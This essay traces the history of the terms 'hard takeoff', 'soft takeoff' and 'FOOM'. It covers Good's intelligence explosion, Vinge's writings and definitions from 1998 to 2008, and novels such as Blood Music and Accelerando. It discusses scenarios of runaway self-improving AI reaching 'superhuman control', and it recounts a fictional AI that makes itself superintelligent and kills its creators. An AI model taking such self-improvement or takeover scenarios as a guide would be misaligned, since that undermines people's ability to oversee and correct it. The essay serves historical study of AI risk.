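# Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and FOOM: where the terms came from and what they first meant

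## The idea of runaway intelligence before it had takeoff terms

"Hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "FOOM" describe ways intelligence might far surpass the human level, in machines or in people enhanced by technology. A hard takeoff reaches superhuman intelligence very quickly, and a soft takeoff reaches it gradually. FOOM is a sound-word for one AI rapidly improving itself far past everything around it. The terms matter in arguments about AI risk largely because a society could experiment and correct its mistakes over decades, but probably not over days.

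Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and FOOM began in different texts with different meanings, though many writers now use FOOM as a livelier synonym for hard takeoff and soft takeoff as the opposite of both. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in definitions dating from 1998 to 2008, distinguished hard from soft takeoff by how long it lasted. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated FOOM on a blog in 2008, argued much of the time about whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the economy. That question is separate from speed, because one project could pull ahead slowly, or the whole world could change fast.

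Four questions bring out such differences between one author and another:

1. What takes off? It could be one computer program, a network together with its users, a group of enhanced humans or an entire economy. The futurist Anders Sandberg, in a post that appears in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, recalled workshop participants with confident views on the speed of self-improvement in "AIs, brain emulation collectives or economies". (A brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain.)
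2. Between which levels? A takeoff might start below human ability, at it or already above it. It might end just past the cleverest human or at superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of any human.
3. How fast? A figure in days or years means little until the author says when the clock starts and when it stops.
4. How widely? In a local takeoff the growth stays concentrated in one project or machine. In a distributed takeoff many actors, or the whole economy, share it.

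The underlying idea is older than any of the three names, and its best-known early statements leave several of these questions open.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The standard reference is a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). According to Good's note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

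Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Good concludes that it could design even better machines. His unstated step is that people were good enough designers to produce the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to produce a better one. He says there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

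Strictly, the premises yield only one improvement, and an explosion needs that step to repeat. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers makes the repetition explicit, restating the argument so that "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in ability helps to produce the next.

Good doesn't say how long an intelligence explosion would take. His premises don't fix how long a machine needs to design its successor, or how much better the successor will be. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years however many generations follow. If every redesign takes two years, ten of them take twenty years. If the problems get harder faster than the designers improve, so that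 each redesign takes twice as long as the last, ten of them take 2,046 years. All three schedules fit Good's premises, although the word "explosion" suggests something faster than the third.

In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky recalled that he and others had "half-seriously" speculated that if computing speeds double every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. This acceleration depends on an assumption about how research time scales with computing speed, which Good's argument does not include.

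Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This forecast covers when the process would begin but doesn't indicate how long it would last. In Good's paper, a line of machines takes off from a level already far above the best human in every intellectual activity. The key passage doesn't specify whether those machines would belong to one laboratory or spread across the world.

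Good was not the first to have the general idea. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, collected earlier statements in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under the name lukeprog (2012). In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that above a certain critical size, automata could build automata more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good himself had described the "explosion" in 1959. Turing's remark comes closest to a claim about speed, but it is vague. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

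### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience with a paper for a NASA symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers, who published the proceedings as *Vision 21* (1993), wanted to stimulate thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and expected it to change the world so much that existing models of the future would stop working.

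Vinge's answer to the first question is much broader than Good's and includes four routes. Computers might "wake up" and become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain directly. The self-improving program is therefore one possibility among several in the essay. Vinge calls the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA. He thinks it is very likely an easier road than pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

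The essay describes the speed of the change vividly but imprecisely. Vinge reasons by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can imagine possible outcomes and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations far faster still would bring a comparable break. They might also create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". The resulting change would discard the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge expects it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

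Vinge also mentions shorter periods in the essay, but none is his estimate of how long the passage from human to superhuman ability would take. He says the novelist Greg Bear pictured the major changes "happening in a matter of hours", but that describes Bear's story. He also asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", where "that" is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and answers only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. He expects the arrival itself to be abrupt, but he expects slow symptoms before it, as machines take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas become commonplace ever sooner.

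Vinge distinguishes two levels of superhuman intelligence. A mind like a human's that merely runs much faster is "weakly" superhuman, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would be different in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. His best guesses about the world after the Singularity concern the strong kind. He says little about how widely the change would spread, but writes that if networked computers are common enough, it may seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". That is closer to a change across many machines than to a breakout from one laboratory.

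Vinge also allows that none of this might happen. At a 1992 workshop he describes, a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress could level off before machine intelligence emerged, because people couldn't automate the design work that further progress required.

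The 1993 essay does not contain the word "takeoff" or "take-off". Vinge's images are a runaway, an awakening and an avalanche. His closest image to flight compares the approaching Singularity to a shock wave in a fast-moving gas, but that concerns an object already at high speed. The word is also absent from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version he published in *Whole Earth Review*. That version also drops the sentence about Bear and the hours. Somebody may have used the word aloud at the symposium, since the proceedings also include transcripts of the talks and of a panel discussion.

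Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, defines both "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", but in a passage added after 1993. The credit line on its first page mentions only the 1993 presentation, so anyone who copied the passage with that credit line would date the terms five years or more too early. The wording shows that the text was updated: one addition says "Now in 2003", and the takeoff passage refers back to "the 1993 essay". Another addition raises a new objection to the runaway, which Vinge had come to think the strongest, that people may never learn to organise software well enough to exploit powerful hardware. He half-jokingly proposes a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so if hardware doubled every two years, each doubling would bring only the same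 fixed gain.

### What "takeoff" already meant

In ordinary English, a takeoff is the moment when an aircraft leaves the ground and, by extension, the start of any rapid rise. Economists used the word more specifically. The economic historian W. W. Rostow circulated a paper, *The take-off into self-sustained growth* (1955), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the textbook chapter *Historical growth modelling* traces the notion back to a book he published a few years earlier. In the best-known version, *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) sorted all societies into five stages, from traditional society to high mass-consumption.

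Take-off is Rostow's third stage, the interval in which a society finally overcomes the old resistances to steady growth and growth becomes its "normal condition". Investment and savings may rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. New industries expand and their owners reinvest much of the profit in new plant, while farming becomes commercial. "In a decade or two" the economy and the political structure change enough for growth to continue regularly. Rostow dates Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783 and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century, and he thinks India and China began theirs in the 1950s.

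In Rostow's usage, a national economy takes off over ten or twenty years, sometimes longer, and reaches a steady rate of growth. Later talk of AI takeoff obviously resembles this, but the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone could have used the aircraft metaphor. Vinge uses the takeoff terms in the 2013 reprint but does not list Rostow in its references.

### What the surviving records can show

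Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians email list, which belonged to a 1990s movement that favoured transforming humans through technology. According to Luke Muehlhauser, the list began in 1991 and its early subscribers agreed to keep their messages private. He first wrote that this covered everything before 1998, but said he had probably got the year wrong after the programmer Wei Dai, who set up a public copy of the archive, pointed out that it included messages from 1996 and 1997. The public archive is still missing roughly the first five years, so a search of it would not find a use of "hard takeoff" from 1994, for example.

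*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists about 130,000 surviving messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The archive of the successor list begins about a year and a half after those messages end. Individual dates also need checking. One folder in the archive, headed Extropians, runs from 25 July 1996 to 7 February 2036, so at least one sender's computer clock was badly wrong. A message's place in a thread and the replies to it are often better evidence of its date than its timestamp.

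In a letter, Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the first usage of "Singularity" "in the domain of futurism". But Vinge's own 1993 essay quotes a 1958 passage in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrases von Neumann as speaking of "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge comments that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Vinge can therefore be credited with the first usage only in this newer sense. Yudkowsky's letter also complained that the meaning was changing again, as people began to apply the word to any graph that shoots up to infinity.

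The public archives can show the earliest use of a takeoff term found so far, but not who coined it. A reliably dated message proves that somebody was using the term by that day. A writer who defines the term may be introducing it, while one who uses it without explanation probably expects some readers to know it already.

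## Science fiction as the source of examples

Several of the people who first discussed the Singularity online had met the idea in Vinge's novels and stories. The surviving evidence suggests, however, that the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" started in non-fiction, and that fiction later supplied examples of them. The earliest use found in a novel dates from 2003, five years after Vinge discussed takeoff in his non-fiction replies to commentators on the Singularity.

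### The phrases in novels

In *Singularity Sky*, a 2003 novel by the British writer Charles Stross, visitors called the Festival arrive in orbit around a pre-industrial colony world, and their machines copy any object to order without human help. Appell (2025), in *Too Close to the Blowtorch of Progress*, quotes Stross's account of the result: "A hard take-off singularity ripped up social systems and economies". Just before this, Stross explains a singularity as a point where the rate of change goes exponential and heads for infinity. He doesn't explain "hard take-off", but a reader could guess the meaning from the plot, in which the old order breaks down "within days", according to a review in the magazine Strange Horizons.

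In this passage an economy takes off, but no machine designs a better machine and nobody becomes more intelligent. Stross is using "singularity" in the looser sense that Yudkowsky had complained about, to mean a steep curve. He may well have picked up the phrase from online discussion of the Singularity. The same passage mentions an "Extropian dissident underground", so he certainly knew of the movement. That evidence is only circumstantial, and he could have written the sentence some years before the book came out.

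No use of "soft takeoff" in fiction before 2010 has turned up so far. The closest phrase is "Slow Takeoff", the title of the first part of Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005).

Novelists gave the discussion at least one catchphrase, "the rapture of the nerds," which *Humanity 2.0* (The American Interest, 2007) quotes from Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division*. A character in *Accelerando* repeats the joke, and Stross thanks MacLeod for comments on the drafts. The joke is about people's faith in the Singularity, not how fast it would happen. Earlier uses of the takeoff terms may still turn up, because many novels and magazines of the 1990s are not freely searchable.

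### "Blood Music" as a hard takeoff

Vinge (2005) gave Greg Bear's "Blood Music" as the only example of a hard takeoff in his slides for the September conference Accelerating Change. Bear published it as a story in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. The new intelligence that takes off in it consists of cells rather than a computer program or a research project.

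*Blood Music by Greg Bear* (Hawley, 2019) summarises the novel's plot. Vergil Ulam, a bioengineer at a California company, has spent two years turning lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, into what he calls autonomous organic computers. At an early stage, his computing bacteria are as intelligent as mice, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music*. His employer finds out and fires him. Ulam destroys his records and injects himself with the cells, hoping to recover them in another laboratory. Two weeks later, he still has no laboratory, and it is too late to remove the cells.

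The cells then learn to convert other kinds of cell, and Ulam concludes that they could also leave his body. He wonders when they will notice the organism they live in, and soon he hears them speaking inside his head. They also rewrite their own genetic material, which is about as close as Bear comes to Good's machines designing better machines. Eventually they absorb most of the life in North America into one thinking community, and their thought becomes powerful enough to alter the physical universe. The takeoff starts in one man's bloodstream, at roughly the intelligence of a laboratory animal, and ends far above any human.

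It is harder to say how long this takes. Vinge wrote of hours in his 1993 essay, and his 2005 slide puts a hard takeoff at perhaps under 100 hours. The novel covers much more time than that. The research takes two years, and the cells spend more than two weeks inside Ulam. Hawley gives no figure for the spread across the continent, and the reviewer Campbell says only that it happens "before long". Vinge's bibliography lists the magazine story first, so he may have had the shorter version in mind. The novel could fit a 100-hour limit only if the count starts after the cells have become intelligent and begun to spread.

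A few of Bear's characters get some warning, but it comes too late. Ulam's first symptoms are a craving for sweets, sharper eyesight and a better sex life, none of which would alarm a public health authority. His friend Edward Milligan, a doctor, understands the danger and kills him. By then the cells can spread through a handshake, and Michael Bernard, whom Hawley calls the head of the company, realises that nobody can stop them from spreading through the United States. Bernard is infected too, and flies to an isolation laboratory in Germany.

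This fits the other half of Vinge's description, in which a hard takeoff comes "without obvious precursors". He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake. He also sketched a few plots for hard takeoffs, including one that begins as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". Ulam conducts his experiment behind his employer's back, so it isn't innocent, but he doesn't intend to transform a continent.

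Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27* (2022) puts "Blood Music" in a different category, praising it as one of the best fictional treatments of grey goo, the name for tiny replicators that multiply until they consume everything. Bear's cells do spread by replicating. But grey goo needn't be intelligent, and Vinge could use the story as an example of a hard takeoff because the cells also think.

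### *Accelerando* as a soft takeoff

For soft takeoff, Vinge's September slides list two non-fiction books, *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, along with *Accelerando*. Vinge had already recommended *Accelerando* in April, before its publication, in slides for a USENIX computing conference (Vinge, 2005). He called it one of the most interesting recent attempts at the nearly impossible task of writing a fun story about characters "slipping beyond human ken". He also discussed both kinds of takeoff in that talk, but did not yet assign the book to either.

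*Accelerando* opens in a recognisable Amsterdam. Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas for a living, takes a phone call from an AI that taught itself English partly from children's television and wants to defect from Russia. Researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters, one neuron at a time. Meanwhile, patent lawyers, tax inspectors and NASA carry on much as before. According to the blog post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a decade passes between chapters, so the nine chapters span about eighty years.

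Stross writes that by the fifth decade of the century, the previous ten years have brought more technological advances than all earlier human history. The best minds now live in space, surrounded by software extensions that far outperform their biological brains. Later, eight out of ten people take part in the transformation, while machines break up Mercury to make computers. People, their software, uploaded minds and companies all change together, and no single AI or laboratory gets far ahead of the rest, so the takeoff is distributed as well as slow.

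Even so, the change isn't smooth. One of the book's news bulletins comes from "the last megasecond before the discontinuity", a period of about eleven and a half days, when the solar system has 10³³ MIPS (million instructions per second) of computing power. A later bulletin gives 10⁴² MIPS, a billion times as much. Someone who timed only the steepest part of the curve might call the takeoff hard, but Vinge's label makes sense if the timing starts with the lobsters.

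Stross's characters disagree about when the Singularity happened. Aboard a tiny starship, a journalist asks several uploaded passengers when it took place. Pierre says it was four years earlier, when the ship's computer started running them. Su Ang says it was decades ago, when Manfred freed the uploaded lobsters. Boris insists that it hasn't happened, because it would require an infinite rate of change. Pierre then changes his mind and proposes a morning in June 1969, when one computer on the early internet first sent packets to another. Vinge allows for this kind of dispute in his slide, where he writes that the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be "a matter of debate".

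Stross's "Slow Takeoff" and Vinge's "soft takeoff" cover different periods. Stross divides *Accelerando* into "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflection" and "Singularity", so his takeoff is the early build-up and ends well before the Singularity. Vinge uses "takeoff" for the whole transition through the Singularity, and he applies "soft" to the entire novel. The chapters first appeared as separate stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between June 2001 and December 2004, and the part titles may date only from the 2005 book.

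If *Accelerando* and "Blood Music" are the standard examples of soft and hard takeoff, a takeoff's speed is a poor guide to how it ends. Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and very few in a hard one. For the hopeful case he pointed readers to Kurzweil and Moravec but not to Stross. In a comment on *Accelerando as a Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff Story*, Stross objected that the book is much less optimistic than the post suggests, since most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter and the apparent human survivors at the end are simulations run by an AI that poses as a pet cat. Campbell points out that the cells in "Blood Music" absorb people without destroying them and leave alone anyone who refuses.

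### Vinge's own stories

Vinge also cited his own fiction in the September talk, but to illustrate possible routes to the Singularity rather than its speed. Under intelligence amplification he listed "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee, the first subject of an experiment that gives him human intelligence. He named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest story he knew of in which a link between brain and computer amplifies intelligence.

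The chimpanzee's intelligence stops at about the human level, so "Bookworm, Run!" contains no takeoff in the later sense. The story mattered to the Extropians partly because of a postscript that Vinge added later. In a message quoted on their list on 1 December 1996, Yudkowsky recalled first encountering the Singularity in that postscript. His outline for explaining the idea to newcomers included "recursive intelligence amplification", meaning that smarter people would find ways to become smarter still. The word "takeoff" appears in neither his quoted remarks nor the reply by another subscriber, Damien Sullivan.

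*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) has a much larger transition, but the main characters miss it because they are in stasis, a kind of suspended time. They come out to find the Earth empty of people. Yudkowsky quotes a 1998 message to the list from the programmer Hal Finney, who had first learned of the Singularity from this novel. Finney noticed that advanced AI did not seem to have caused the transition. Clues from the character who lived closest to the event suggested that technology had given people something like telepathy, and that humanity was merging into a group mind. Vinge never settles what happened, and the survivors had no way to measure how long it took.

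One practical reason for this vagueness is that a novelist will struggle to write from inside a superhuman mind if nobody can understand one. The SF Encyclopedia lists ways around the problem, such as showing the effects on animals, or on people who are immune to the change, as in "Blood Music". Vinge said in his April talk that many hard science fiction writers felt they had to address the Singularity, if only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage. Such stories can make a transition feel sudden or gradual without specifying how many hours or years it takes.

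*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) comes closest to the later picture of one AI racing ahead of everyone. Human researchers exploring an ancient alien archive believe they are being careful, but they accidentally revive a hostile AI, which makes itself superintelligent and kills them. Vinge calls such superintelligences Powers. This AI comes from the remains of an old Power, so it isn't a new invention passing the human level for the first time.

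Vinge divides the novel's galaxy into zones, and more advanced technology works in the outer ones. Readers commenting on the *Accelerando* post disagreed about what makes the Power's rise possible. One attributed it to the algorithm in the archive, and contrasted this with *Accelerando*, where the sheer quantity of computing hardware carries a whole society upwards. Another replied that the algorithm could run only because the archive lay in a zone that permits enormous computation. Even without the zones, people can disagree about whether a sudden takeoff needs a clever program or a great deal of hardware. Vinge did not list the novel as an example of a hard takeoff in either of his 2005 talks.

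Yudkowsky drew his own distinction between these books in his reply to Finney on 12 September 1998. He classed "Bookworm, Run!", "True Names" (1981) and the series that includes *Marooned in Realtime* as stories of enhanced human intelligence. In "True Names" the enhancement comes through links between brains and computers. He wrote that, of Vinge's works, only *A Fire Upon the Deep* had Powers of pure AI. Enhancement, he argued, would have "a relatively long takeoff time" because each cycle has two stages, in which technology improves people and those people must then improve the technology, while an AI that improves itself needs only one.

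Yudkowsky thought the slower cycle was great for stories, but that a story about a pure-AI Power needed something like Vinge's zones to keep it manageable. In real life he expected AI to come first, because surgical methods of enhancing intelligence would need years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. In his message he used "takeoff" to refer to a length of time, but he did not call either kind hard or soft.

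## Vernor Vinge's hard and soft takeoff, 1998 to 2008

By September 1998, Vinge was using "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" for two of the three broad futures he thought worth planning for, in a public discussion of his ideas that Robin Hanson had organised. He put numbers to the terms only later, between 2003 and 2008, and the numbers changed from one text to the next. Throughout, he drew the distinction because he thought people might be able to steer a slow transition but probably not a fast one.

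### The 1998 discussion

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to examine any single claim closely. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment, who included I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. None of those three sent anything, but 13 others did, including the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, Yudkowsky, and Hanson himself. Each could write up to 1,500 words, and all 13 comments were online when Hanson (1998) announced the event to the Extropians list on 17 August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*.

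Vinge's replies were online by 2 September, when Hanson (1998) announced the dates of the open debate in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. Vinge had warned Hanson that his work at San Diego State University, where he taught, might make him "slow and/or brief". The debate opened on the list on 6 September and ran for two weeks. (Hanson gave the last day as the 19th at the time, and as the 20th in his later introduction.) The day after it opened, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has begun*, asked everyone to concentrate on a few central issues and to make their claims clear before arguing about them.

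Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than any in the past. He described everything else in his replies as conjectures and scenarios, and said that they did not all fit together. His remarks about takeoff are among these, so it would be a mistake to read them as a single theory.

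More had doubted two assumptions in Vinge's work. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level. The second was that everything would change within hours or days, or a few weeks at most, once greater-than-human intelligence existed. Vinge replied to the second point that he did expect the transition to be "superfast", and then wrote, "A slow transition (soft takeoff) would be ever so much safer". He added that he hoped for a slow one. The quoted sentence about soft takeoff is the closest he came to a definition in 1998, and it contains no figure.

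"Soft takeoff" comes up twice more in the replies. Hanson had complained that talk of an "unknowable" future stopped people from thinking. Vinge agreed that they should speculate about superhuman minds, and said that in a soft take-off it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so, presumably because people would have time to act on their guesses. He also mentioned a soft-takeoff scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else. "Hard take-off" appears once, in a story about an arms race. Vinge wrote both terms with and without the hyphen, so searching the archives for only one spelling will miss some uses.

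### Looking for an earlier use

Vinge used both terms as if some of his readers would know them already. Hanson's invited comment is a better clue, because it contrasts the rapid acceleration that Vinge expected with a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century", and Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks. If he didn't revise the comment after 17 August, it predates Vinge's replies by up to two weeks and contains the earliest use of "soft takeoff" found so far.

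Hanson was probably quoting Vinge. He also put quotation marks around "things are completely unknowable", which Vinge had said in an interview with Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine. Kelly (2010) reposted the interview in *Singular Visionary*. It must date from about 1995, since one question places it 14 years after "True Names". So Hanson had been reading Vinge's interviews as well as his essay. But this interview can't be the source of "soft take-off", because Vinge doesn't use the term in it. On speed, he says only that people would make machines smarter than any human "soon thereafter", meaning soon after making machines as smart as humans.

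"Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", an essay Vinge wrote for a British science fiction convention in 1996 and attached to his replies, doesn't use the takeoff terms either. They might appear in an interview that More and Natasha Vita-More conducted with him in 1997. Vinge recalls that More questioned the step from human-level AI to superintelligence there too, and they could easily have gone on to discuss its speed. No copy of the interview has turned up.

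The surviving record is therefore consistent with Vinge starting to use the terms between about 1996 and the summer of 1998, though their absence from a few earlier texts is weak evidence that he didn't know them. The record also doesn't show who coined them. He could have heard them from a colleague or from an audience member at one of his talks.

### Three futures and a set of bets

On 16 September, Hanson forwarded a message to the list on Vinge's behalf. In that message, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) divided the future into three cases "for planning purposes". In the first, the Singularity doesn't happen, or at least nobody can recognise it. The second is a hard takeoff, and the third is a soft takeoff. He didn't define either kind of takeoff, but said that a large variety of mechanisms could produce each.

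He then went back over the four routes in his 1993 essay. He noted that AI carried a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". Intelligence amplification might be slow to develop but explosive once it arrived, and it could "sneak up on us" from research that the public did not think relevant. He did not comment on the speed of the other two routes, the internet and biology. He also said he had not ruled out uploading, which Bostrom had discussed. Uploading avoided the arguments most people made that machine intelligence was impossible, but in its simplest form it would only make human minds run faster, which Vinge counted as weak superhumanity.

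Two further routes had impressed Vinge since 1993. One was the evolution of "fine-grained distributed systems", in which very large numbers of small processors work together. The other was the scenario in Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993), in which humans and machines merge into a global superorganism. Vinge expected this second route to be "a very 'gentle' take off", and recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought it had happened centuries ago.

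Vinge called betting "really foolish now", but he ranked the outcomes anyway, from most to least probable, as of the morning of 15 September:

1. A "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution".
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with the next item.
4. Metaman.

A fifth line contained only an ellipsis.

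In the first bet, Vinge's favourite scenario was an extremely fast takeoff spread across a multitude of devices, so he didn't think a hard takeoff had to be the work of one machine in one laboratory. In the essay he attached to his replies, he imagines what might result, a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which merge and separate as their tasks require. However, he describes only the hardware as distributed. He does not say who would control all those small processors, and one company or government could own them all, so it is unclear whether power would be as widely spread as the machines.

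Vinge ranked the entries without giving probabilities, so he could have put a very hard takeoff first while thinking its chance was well below half. The first entry combines a speed with a mechanism, while the third and fourth name only mechanisms. No entry is labelled "soft takeoff", although Metaman clearly belongs there. Intelligence amplification could count as either hard or soft, because Vinge expected a slow build-up that might end in an explosion.

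The second bet concerns the failure of software to keep up with hardware. Vinge's 1998 replies already included his half-joking law about this, which he later added to the 1993 essay. They also suggested what to watch for. He would bet on failure if programmers kept treating building large systems as engineering, with fully predictable methods, but he thought the Singularity was probably on its way if the most powerful systems came to need descriptions in animal or biological terms.

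Vinge (2007) worked out the failure case at greater length in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking given that February. In his scenario, ambitious software projects fail, so demand for better hardware falls. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, so the talk fits the order of his 1998 bets reasonably well.

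### The definitions of 2003, 2005 and 2008

In an online chat in June 2002, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge said he considered Greg Bear's fast scenario possible, with "second and third generation stuff" arriving in "a matter of weeks". Kurzweil's forecast was far slower. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and the change to outrun human understanding around the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky sent in a question about the gap, and Kurzweil answered that the machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with other technologies.

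In the revised version of his 1993 essay, Vinge defined a hard takeoff as one in which "the transition to superhuman control takes just a few hundred hours", and a soft takeoff as one that takes decades, perhaps more than a century. The upper figure is similar to the "about a century" in Hanson's 1998 comment.

This passage seems to date from 2003, since the words "Now in 2003" appear elsewhere in the anthology reprint. In an email of 19 December 2002, Stross reported that *Whole Earth Review* was planning an issue on the Singularity, which he thought would appear in spring 2003, and had invited Vinge to contribute. The anthology text also opens with the same words as the version Vinge prepared for that magazine in 1993, so he seems to have annotated the magazine version and not the NASA paper. The newest work in his list of references appeared in 2000. If he had written the takeoff passage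 after 2005, he would probably have cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, as he did in his slides that year.

The slides in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) have lower figures for both terms. David Orban, a technologist, interviewed Vinge on 31 March 2008, and the transcript in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) has a similar figure for a hard takeoff.

| Year | Text | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
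|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Vinge, replies to the commentators | No figure | A "slow transition", no figure |
| 2003 | Vinge, revised essay | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| 2005 | Vinge, conference slides | Perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors | Years |
| 2008 | Orban, interview | About 100 hours | No figure given for the term |

A hundred hours is just over four days, and 300 hours is twelve and a half. The difference hardly matters for most practical purposes, because governments could rarely pass a law or agree a treaty in either period. The change in the definition of soft takeoff matters more, because a five-year transition was neither hard nor soft by the 2003 definitions but was soft by those of 2005. In both versions, Vinge had no name for transitions of intermediate length, such as three months, although that would leave people very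 little time to respond.

The figures may also measure different stretches of the process. The 2003 definition ends with "superhuman control", which suggests machines that are in charge as well as intelligent, but Vinge doesn't give a starting level. The 2005 slide refers to the transition "through the Singularity". In 2008 he said that a "rapid bootstrap" might follow "once you got superhuman intelligence", so he seems to be timing from about the point where other people would stop.

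### Why Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible

Vinge's main argument was still the analogy with evolution from his 1993 essay. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes Vinge's reply to Bostrom and finds that it does little more than rephrase that essay. Vinge did add that progress might look almost vertical on a graph when seen from the human phase.

A rough calculation shows how such an argument could lead to an estimate in hours. To fit a century of progress, or about 877,000 hours, into 100 hours, minds would have to make progress nearly 9,000 times as fast. Vinge had put the step from natural selection to human foresight at "thousands of times", so if the coming step were about as large, a figure in the hundreds of hours wouldn't be absurd. Vinge does not do this calculation himself, and it works only if the speed of thinking is what limits progress. In his comment, More had objected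 that even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Hanson made a different objection. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he offered two counterexamples. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, though human brains got no faster. Over the next century, computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress hardly rose. Hanson measured progress by growth in world output, and he admitted that this might be the wrong measure. He also thought that Vinge was reasonable to allow for a slower transition, but that this was not an argument for the fast one.

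Vinge did not answer these points in his message of 16 September. Hanson replied 33 minutes later and gave up trying to focus the debate. He concluded that Vinge's opinions about speed were dramatic but were not part of his concept of the Singularity, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them. This seems a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason, though a brief one. But Hanson was right that the concept and the speed are separate, because Vinge himself classed a soft takeoff as a full Singularity. Meanwhile, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing in other messages about whether an AI could improve itself suddenly.

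By 2008 Vinge had added to his case for a hard takeoff by moving the analogy back to the Stone Age and considering how humans seemed to the animals. A species can evolve to hunt another species, but only slowly, whereas Palaeolithic humans could learn a new way of hunting and use it almost at once. To the local animals they must have seemed "preternaturally fast". Something smarter than humans might have a similar advantage over them.

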